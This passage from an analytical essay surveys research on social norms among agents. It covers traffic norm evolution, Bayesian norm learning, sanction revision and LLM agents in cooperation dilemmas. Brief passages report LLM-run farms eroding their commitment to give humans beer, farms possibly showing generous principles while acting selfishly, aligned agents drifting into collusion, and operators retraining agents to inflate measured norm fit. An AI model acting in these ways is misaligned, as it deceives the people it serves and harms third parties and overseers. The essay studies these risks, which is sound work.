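The paper's table swaps the 90% and 10% figures, but its text and other results support the order given here. Some populations adopted driving on, because the car in front doesn't always stop and the time saved can seem worth the risk.

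The program counts a norm as evolutionarily stable once every car has adopted it. Universal adoption alone is weak evidence of stability, because the replicator formula multiplies a norm's share by its relative fitness. A norm whose share has fallen to zero can therefore never return, however good it is. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related point that societies of language model agents may behave alike but differ in how stable their norms are.

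A separate invasion test is more convincing. The researchers started 100 runs with all cars following a set of norms that the program had produced, then added cars following random alternatives in every round. In one run, 2,500 rival sets of norms appeared within 200 rounds. The share of cars following the original norms sometimes fell for a few rounds, but every car was following them at the end of all 100 runs.

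The researchers then varied the drivers' payoff for stopping, with 1,000 runs for each value. The payoff was still 0 for a crash and 1 for driving on safely.

| Payoff for stopping | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cars never give way, and the norms prevent no collisions |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | The norms prevent up to 80% of collisions |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | The norms prevent up to 93% of collisions |
| 1 | Cars always give way, so nobody crashes and nobody moves |

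If a designer scores safety from −1 (no collisions prevented) to 1 (all collisions prevented), the same program on the same roads produces anything from the worst score to the best, depending on the drivers' preferences. The best score comes from a permanent traffic jam, so a designer who also wants cars to arrive would have to include that in the value being measured. The paper acknowledges that its method can't produce norms for a collective goal that conflicts with the agents' own goals, and proposes adding sanctions.

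At a payoff of 0, "never give way" isn't evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Against drivers who never give way, a driver who gives way to the right gets 0, the same as those drivers get against each other. Against drivers who give way to the right, both kinds get 0.5. Both conditions in the definition therefore fail, and selection neither removes a small group of drivers who give way to the right nor helps it grow. This may partly explain why these runs took an average of 286 rounds to settle.

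### What the assumption of obedience hides

Drivers in these experiments can change their norm between rounds, but they always obey the one they hold. A driver who doesn't want to comply with a norm can still switch to "never give way". Where everyone gives way to the right, obeying is in the driver's interest, because a driver who should stop gets 0.7 for stopping and would crash by going.

The assumption hides violations that benefit the violator because other drivers react to them. Suppose that law-abiding drivers brake when someone pulls out in front of them. A pushy driver who always pulls out then gets 1 in every encounter with a law-abiding driver, while two law-abiding drivers average 0.85. Pushy drivers would spread until they made up about 18% of the population, when crashes with each other would cancel out their advantage. Pushy drivers follow the norm "never give way", which in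 the original game averages only 0.5 against drivers who give way to the right, because half of the encounters end in a crash. But none of the four norms can describe the law-abiding drivers' braking, because each norm fixes what a car does before either car has moved. An invasion test can show only that a norm resists its rivals when drivers react in the ways the designer included.

### Norms that agents infer from one another

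Agents can also adopt a norm because they believe that others follow it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model this with norm-augmented Markov games. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act at each step, their actions determine (possibly with some randomness) the next state of the environment, and each agent collects its own rewards. Oldenburg and Tan add a list of possible norms. Each agent assigns every norm ν a probability P(ν) that everyone is following it, apart from occasional lapses. Breaking a norm also has an internal cost C(ν), which works like a guilty conscience. An agent that would otherwise get the reward R gets

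R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν),

where the sum runs over the norms it has broken. An agent who considers a norm 50% likely, and would lose 4 by breaking a norm it was sure of, breaks it only for a gain of more than 2. This is the deterrence condition again, with belief in place of the chance of detection and conscience in place of the fine.

Agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If they see a hungry agent walk past apples on someone else's land, they assign a higher probability to a norm against taking the apples. Calculating the expected loss over all possible sets of norms would take too long, so the agents use one of two shortcuts. Some comply with every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold. Others draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs, follow it for a while and draw again.

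A normative equilibrium is a state in which all agents have the same beliefs about the norms, none expects to gain by behaving differently, and each expects to comply nearly all the time with the norms it believes in. If the beliefs concentrate on one normative system, that system is stable. This definition builds on the correlated equilibrium, in which agents may base their actions on a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, also argues that the correlated equilibrium fits norms better than the Nash equilibrium.

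Agents weigh the internal penalty for violating a norm against what they would gain, so almost any norm can be in equilibrium. Oldenburg and Tan point out that if agents are sure enough of a normative system, a designer can guarantee its stability by making the penalty high enough. This helps a designer who builds the agents, but not one who has to regulate agents built by others.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the model in a simulated world where agents eat apples, which stop growing back if nobody cleans the river. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a duty for cleaners to clean the river and a duty for farmers to pay them. A newcomer watched for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. It learned 83% of the norms in force, whereas methods without an explicit model of norms need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were real. For example, the cleaners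 never let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and sometimes concluded that doing so was forbidden.

The five norms raised total rewards and kept most of the apple fields productive. Some also persisted after the agents who started them had died. In an experiment with six agents, each agent died after a fixed time and was replaced by a newcomer with only weak beliefs. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The cleaners' duty disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because newcomers had few chances to see anyone perform it, and partly because agents drew new norms every 10 steps and abandoned half-finished cleaning.

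Three agents that started with no norms also came to agree on some without punishment. Many of these norms benefited nobody, but shared belief made them stable.

Oldenburg and Tan suggest that some of the surviving norms are evolutionarily stable as well as in equilibrium. Their experiment tests a weaker claim, because every newcomer had the same strong motive to comply with whatever norms it learned. An agent without that motive might have eaten better than the rest, but no such agents could enter the population, and eating well did not give an agent more successors.

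### Revising sanctions while the system runs

A designer who can't rely on conscience can adjust the sanctions as behaviour changes. *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) argues that designers can rarely specify norms in advance that work in all circumstances. Their earlier paper, *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), describes a program that monitors a running system. The program uses a Bayesian network, a model of how some facts make others more or less likely, to learn how obeying or violating each norm affects the system's objectives. It then changes the sanctions, using some knowledge of what the agents prefer. In a traffic simulator, it settled on suitable sanctions faster than methods without that knowledge.

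Whether such a process settles depends on how strongly the designer reacts. Suppose agents' gains from a violation are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the designer catches every violation. With a fine of 6, 40% of agents violate the norm. The designer wants a violation rate of 20% but doesn't know that this requires a fine of 8. After each round, the designer changes the fine by a fixed multiple of the gap between the actual rate and 20%, raising it if the rate is too high and lowering it if the rate is too low.

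| Change in the fine per 10 percentage points | Fines in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 7, 7.5, 7.75, … |
| 2 | 6, 10, 6, 10, … |

The cautious designer approaches the right fine, while the other designer cycles forever, with the violation rate alternating between 40% and 0% from round to round. Information about preferences speeds up the search because a designer who knew how the gains were distributed could set the fine at 8 immediately.

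If every agent gains exactly 5 from breaking a norm, all of them comply when the fine is 6 and none do when it is 4. A designer who lowers the fine whenever everybody complies, perhaps because enforcement is expensive, will keep crossing the threshold. Smaller steps slow this cycle but don't end it, so the designer has to stop revising once the objective is met. But the fine may then become outdated if the population changes.

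Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, object that central revision creates a single point of failure and that the norms in Morales and colleagues' work stay fixed once they emerge. Their own agents keep adjusting norms among themselves. For example, a driver with the right of way may learn to let another driver go first if the other has waited much longer.

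### Norms that benefit someone else

Selection favours norms that help their followers spread, which may not be the norms that promote the designer's value. The conflict is greatest when the benefit goes to someone outside the population. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) shows this with a simulated farming economy run by AI agents. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and they have to trade to make beer. Each farm then gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in taking over vacant farms, which inherit its principles.

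Suppose altruistic farms give away half their beer and selfish farms give away none. If all farms trade with each other, selfish farms invest twice as much as altruistic ones. If each farm's share of the next generation were proportional to its investment, selfish farms would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in seven generations.

Altruists can defend themselves by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. But a farm that shares and trades with anyone escapes punishment, and it does better than the enforcers whenever there are selfish farms to trade with. As such farms spread, selfish ones can return. Axelrod's metanorms have this problem, and Chassang proves that adding any finite number of further levels of enforcement doesn't solve it. A recursive rule does solve it, at least against small groups of deviants. Its followers share, and trade only with farms that share and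 apply the same rule. Following any weaker rule counts as a violation, so a rare deviant finds almost nobody to trade with.

A larger group can still overturn the norm. If enforcers and selfish farms trade only among themselves, and enforcers give away half of their beer, the selfish farms grow faster once they exceed one third of the population. Enforcers entering a selfish population would need to exceed two thirds to grow faster. Random changes in a finite population will therefore turn it selfish much more easily than they will turn it back. Chassang calculates the long-run share of time that the population consists entirely of enforcers, if such changes are rare and equally likely in both directions. With ten farms, this share is about 0.2%, so the norm is absent almost all the time even though it is evolutionarily stable.

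Chassang proposes a pragmatic norm as a remedy. When its followers are a large majority, they share with humans and exclude other farms; otherwise, they behave selfishly. Under suitable conditions, when this norm competes with a selfish alternative, the whole population follows the pragmatic norm at least half of the time.

He also ran the economy with 100 farms controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Every farm started with the same written principles, including one to give humans at least half of its beer, and could revise them after each of 100 rounds. The figures are averages over ten runs.

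| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse to trade with farms that don't | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| The recursive rule | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The pragmatic norm | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The recursive rule kept a larger share for humans than simple enforcement did, but humans got hardly any more beer because the farms refused so many trades. The pragmatic norm did best on both measures, although in this version farms that met a selfish partner still gave away 30%. Sharing declined over time under all four sets of principles. Farms weakened their commitment to humans, attached conditions to it, or crowded it out with notes about seeds and growth, but they rarely dropped it outright.

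The speed of this decline is weak evidence about real systems, because Chassang set high rates of replacement and revision to reduce the computation the simulations needed. The enforcement also depends on farms being able to read each other's principles before they trade. A farm that could display generous principles while acting on selfish ones would keep its trading partners without giving up any beer.

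## Agents that hold values of their own

In the tax model, the fishing game and the inspection game, agents care only about their own payoffs, not the value the designer wants to promote. An agent that cared about the value itself might follow a norm without any reward or threat. Researchers disagree about whether a designer needs such agents or can get the same results from incentives alone.

### Alignment equilibrium

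In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra adapted the Nash equilibrium to agents with values. Suppose each agent i cares about some value, and Algn_i measures how well the course of the game aligns with it. A combination of strategies (e_1, …, e_n) is an alignment equilibrium if no agent can raise its own alignment by deviating alone:

Algn_i(e_1, …, e_i, …, e_n) ≥ Algn_i(e_1, …, e_i′, …, e_n) for every agent i and every alternative strategy e_i′.

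A combination has Pareto optimal alignment if no other combination raises one agent's alignment without lowering another's.

If the game lasts one round and each agent's value is its own payoff, an alignment equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium. With other values, the two can differ. In an alignment equilibrium, agents act on their values, and each agent may have a different value, whereas in alignment in equilibrium, agents act on their payoffs and the value is used only to score the result.

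Montes and Sierra left open the general conditions under which an alignment equilibrium exists, but Nash's theorem partly answers the question. An equilibrium exists if each agent has a finite list of strategies for the whole game and may pick one at random before play begins, because alignments then behave like payoffs in an ordinary finite game. If agents can't randomise, there may be no equilibrium. For example, if agent A values equality and agent B values inequality in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, one of them always has a reason to switch strategies, as in the coin-matching game.

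### Equality and personal gain in a repeated game

Montes and Sierra applied the concept to ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 6, 9, 0 and 3. They scored every round and took the average. If x_A and x_B are the agents' accumulated payoffs, the equality score is

1 − 2 · |x_A − x_B| / (x_A + x_B).

The score for personal gain depends only on the agent's payoff in that round. A payoff of 0 scores −1, 3 scores −1/3, 6 scores 1/3 and 9 scores 1.

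When each agent cooperates with a fixed probability in every round and both value equality, Montes and Sierra find an equilibrium wherever the two probabilities are the same. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, with the same perfect score as mutual cooperation. Only these two combinations have Pareto optimal alignment. An agent that values only equality does best by imitating the other agent.

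The result seems to be only approximate between the extremes. Montes and Sierra inferred it from a grid of simulated scores. In a single round, if B cooperates with probability 0.8, A scores 0.36 on average by matching that probability but 0.6 by always cooperating. The advantage of always cooperating shrinks over more rounds, because luck affects the agents' totals less, but it doesn't vanish.

If both agents value personal gain, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Each then scores −1/3, although both would score 1/3 if they cooperated. The outcome is the same if A values gain and B values equality. A defects in every round, and B does the same to keep their wealth equal. Mutual cooperation would raise A's alignment without lowering B's, but neither agent can achieve it alone.

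Montes and Sierra then let A react to the previous round. A's first move is random, and afterwards it follows one of three rules:

- Tit-for-tat copies B's last move.
- "Mostly cooperate" defects only after both agents defected.
- "Mostly defect" cooperates only after both agents cooperated.

B still cooperates with a fixed probability. When A values equality, the paper reports an equilibrium in which A plays tit-for-tat and B always cooperates. When A values gain, it reports one in which both defect, except perhaps on A's first move. B's value makes no difference in either case.

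They conclude that giving A a reactive strategy shifts the equality equilibrium towards cooperation. Working through the game by hand suggests that the reactive strategies add a good equilibrium but leave the bad one in place. In the bad equilibrium, A mostly defects and B never cooperates. Neither of A's other rules would produce more equality if B keeps defecting. Since A never cooperates again after defecting once, any cooperation by B would on average widen the gap between them. They score about 0.65 on equality in this equilibrium, compared with 0.74 in the cooperative one. Agents that share a value can still get stuck at an outcome that serves it less well.

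### Agents that care about the total

Other values are harder to satisfy through mutual defection. If both agents value prosperity, measured by the total payoff, an agent that switches from defection to cooperation always raises the total by 3, so mutual cooperation is the only alignment equilibrium.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study agents that care about both their own payoff and the total. If u_i is agent i's payoff and W is the sum of all payoffs, the agent maximises

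u_i + λ · W,

where λ (lambda) is zero for a self-interested agent and positive for a prosocial one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs the agent 3 and adds 3 to the total, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 1.

Huang and colleagues argue that incentives alone cannot replace such agents. Their argument has four premises:

1. The best combination of actions depends on the state of the world, and several states are possible.
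2. The rules cannot distinguish all of these states. Any fine, reward or ban must work identically in states that the rules treat as the same.
3. In some group of states that the rules treat as the same, no single combination of actions is best throughout. Huang and colleagues call such a group an incontractible cell.
4. Whichever rules the designer chooses from those available, there is a positive probability of a state in which no best combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested agents.

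Self-interested agents therefore fall short of the best possible expected welfare under every available rule, even if they always reach their best equilibrium. The loss is at least p · γ, where p is the probability of the rarest state and γ is the smallest welfare loss from any suboptimal combination of actions.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the fourth premise. If no best combination is an equilibrium in some state, then welfare in that state must fall short of its maximum, and the theorem only averages this loss over all states. The first three premises do not imply the fourth. Suppose two friends want to meet, indoors if it rains and outdoors otherwise, under rules that can't mention the weather. No single meeting place is always best, but the friends can see the weather, and meeting in the right place is an equilibrium, so they lose no welfare from the incomplete rules.

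Huang and colleagues give two conditions that make the fourth premise true in games where defection is dominant. One is that some agent can defect without leaving evidence that distinguishes defection from cooperation. The other is that the gain from defecting exceeds the largest reward or penalty the rules allow. The tax model has the second kind of limit, since no permitted fine makes a risk-neutral agent pay a 72% tax. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can observe everything relevant and impose unlimited payments. The first version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* described a loss that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate, and the conference abstract uses "common" instead, but the fourth premise states the actual condition.

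The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to this kind of argument in 1999. If the parties to a contract can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs without describing the states. Other economists doubt that real parties can make such a commitment.

Huang and colleagues also prove that prosocial agents can close the gap. If λ is large enough, the best combination of actions becomes an equilibrium in every state, provided that the agents know which state they are in and that any agent who deviated would either lower the total or leave it unchanged without gaining. Prosocial agents thus succeed partly because they can act on information that the rules can't reflect. The theorem doesn't rule out other, worse equilibria.

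### A contract that cannot see effort

Hidden effort illustrates the argument. Suppose two firms play the Prisoner's Dilemma under a contract that prevents defection, but each can cooperate with high or low effort, which the contract cannot observe. Huang and colleagues' formula for adding effort to the game gives these payoffs:

| | B: high effort | B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high effort** | 5.5, 5.5 | 4.75, 6 |
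| **A: low effort** | 6, 4.75 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The total is highest, at 11, when both firms work hard, but either firm can then gain 0.5 by slacking. The contract can't prevent this, because any fine or reward would be the same for both levels of effort. In equilibrium, either one firm works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 10.75, or each works hard with a probability of one third, for an expected total of 10. The loss is modest, between 2% and 9%. Because slacking lowers the total by only 0.25, half of what the firm gains, a prosocial firm works hard for certain only if λ exceeds 2, twice the threshold in the original game.

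Huang and colleagues tested five language models on 30 such scenarios. They told the models to maximise their own payoff, told them to maximise the group's payoff, or gave them no goal. The models played without a contract, with a contract they had negotiated but that nobody enforced, or with one that a program enforced. The table shows how often both players cooperated with high effort.

| | Own payoff | No goal given | Group's payoff |
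|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

With an enforced contract, selfish models' success rate was about 60 percentage points lower than that of prosocial models. In the original game, where effort wasn't hidden, the difference was 16 points, which could be due to chance. This supports the theory, but the percentages exaggerate the loss because a play counts as a failure even if one firm slacks slightly. Under the enforced contract, selfish models earned 63% of what prosocial models earned without one.

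The last column is weak evidence about whether anyone can build prosocial agents. The researchers told these models to maximise the group's total and showed them a table of payoffs, so the models mainly had to find the largest sum. The middle column is more surprising, because models without an assigned goal usually kept an agreement that nobody enforced, though the prompt did tell them to honour their commitment.

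In a second experiment, five agents fished from a lake for up to 12 months. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 fish and kept the lake productive about four months longer. With steady regrowth, the largest sustainable catch was 600 fish. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 fish under steady regrowth, because the agents set their quotas too low and rarely revised them. The rules could have expressed the best quota, but the agents failed to negotiate it.

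A single selfish agent could cause the lake to collapse, and it did better than the others when it was the only exploiter. The case for prosocial agents therefore depends on which other agents are present.

### Platforms that cannot choose their agents

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues for relying on incentives. Agents from different providers may meet on a platform whose designer has little control over their goals. Prosocial prompts and training help only if providers choose to use them, and instructions telling agents to sacrifice their own payoffs may not last under competition. Tewolde therefore wants "morality-agnostic" mechanisms, which make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about themselves.

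Incentives can't stop an agent that wants to commit a violation whatever the penalty, but platforms might be able to learn something about their agents. The forum post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* proposes identifying which properties of agents lead to good outcomes in groups and testing agents for them. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together. A platform might also influence its agents. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a team version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a single aligned agent can spread cooperative behaviour to untrained agents through conversation alone. Conversation could presumably spread bad behaviour too, so a platform could not rely on this without knowing which agents are more persuasive.

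### What language models do unaided

The dispute would matter less if most language models cooperated by default. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In one-shot games, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game. But the prompt instructed every model to maximise its own points, which usually means defecting. The result shows that the models can follow a selfish instruction, but not what they would do without one.

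*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave its models no goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token. Agents could also join a group whose members received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each member of that group earned 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

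| Model | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The first two models are conventional and the others are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. None of the four conventional models in the study free-rode, while most of the reasoning models did at least some of the time. But more reasoning raised o3-mini's average contribution as well as its rate of free-riding.

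Later evidence is also mixed. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models ended a public goods game contributing more than at the start, and only one ended contributing less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model either cooperated far more often than people do or never cooperated. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how their five models played ordinary dilemmas without a goal or a contract. Their estimate for GPT-4o was 4.1, which they treat as a lower bound, and their estimates for the other four models were between 0 and 0.11. A designer can't assume a model will be prosocial, and replacing one model with another could change the outcome completely.

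### Mechanisms that restore cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then gave the same models four kinds of help. With repetition, the same players met again and remembered past moves. With reputation, players changed partners but saw each partner's record. With mediation, a player could let a third party choose its action according to a published plan. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each did.

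The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how mediators and contracts work. Suppose a mediator promises to cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself, and if the other agent delegates, an agent gets 6 by delegating and 3 by defecting. Suppose instead that a contract makes each defector pay the other agent 4. Cooperation is then dominant, because defecting against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 9, less than the 6 from cooperating, and cooperating against a defector brings 4 instead of 0, more than the 3 from defecting.

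Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated games, reputations, delegation and contracts can all support cooperation in equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and that reputations also include information about partners' past partners. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. For example, an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate, and agents can refuse to sign a contract.

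The results varied widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after the replicator dynamics have changed the mix of models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | – |
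| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the occasional cooperator when there was no mechanism, but favoured cooperation under the three mechanisms for which the researchers could simulate selection. Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and more information made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they state the changed incentives explicitly, whereas a partner's record requires interpretation.

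The contracts in these games were complete: they could depend on every action, and the program always enforced them. Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover complete contracts, so the two studies are compatible. Incentives are nearly enough when everything that matters is observable and the rules can reward or penalize it, but agents' values make a difference when effort or other relevant facts are hidden.

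Neither approach protects people outside the game. A prosocial agent helps the designer only if the total welfare it tries to increase includes that of everyone the designer cares about. In the Cournot market, two firms that each wanted to maximise the firms' total profit would divide the market at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion for the same reason, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion as they interact.

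### Fitting values and norms to each other

A designer can try to bring agents' values and norms into line with each other, rather than taking the values as fixed. Ajmeri and colleagues define value–norm equilibrium as a state in which the values of a system's members are aligned with the norms that govern it, so members can act on their values without breaking the norms. Each member is a person or organisation together with the software agent that acts for it.

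Despite its name, this isn't an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, because the definition doesn't require that no agent would gain by deviating. It also doesn't guarantee that the norms are good. Two agents that value only equality fit perfectly with a norm that requires both to defect, yet that norm produces the lowest possible prosperity. A designer who cares about a particular value still has to measure it separately.

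Members' values can differ from a system's norms because members disagree with one another, because they discover their preferences only when they have to act, or because the norms never reflected those preferences. Circumstances can also change, and a vaccination requirement may outlast the pandemic that justified it. Ajmeri and colleagues don't want perfect agreement between values and norms, since a system can function close to equilibrium and some disobedience may be useful.

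It is hard to measure how well norms fit agents' values. Norms are usually explicit rules, but observers have to infer values from behaviour, and there is no common format for comparing the two. To tell whether agents comply out of conviction or fear of sanctions, a designer could suspend the sanctions and see whether compliance lasts, much as Baumann and colleagues did when they switched off their planner. That test would be reckless for a norm that prevents serious harm. A good average fit can also hide a minority of agents whose values the norms violate.

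To maintain the fit, the organisation can revise its norms and members can reconsider their values. Ajmeri and colleagues point out risks in relying on either process alone. Norms that follow every change in members' preferences may serve passing demands, but if members never reconsider their values, the organisation may need ever more rigid or complicated norms. Revising norms slowly leaves outdated ones in force, while revising them quickly makes it hard for members to coordinate.

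Both processes can be abused. If complaints trigger a revision, self-interested members have a reason to exaggerate them, just as agents could misstate their goals when a designer chose social laws based on declared weights. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want revision procedures that resist manipulation. An operator could also raise the measured fit by retraining software agents to approve of the existing norms, without making the people they act for any better off.
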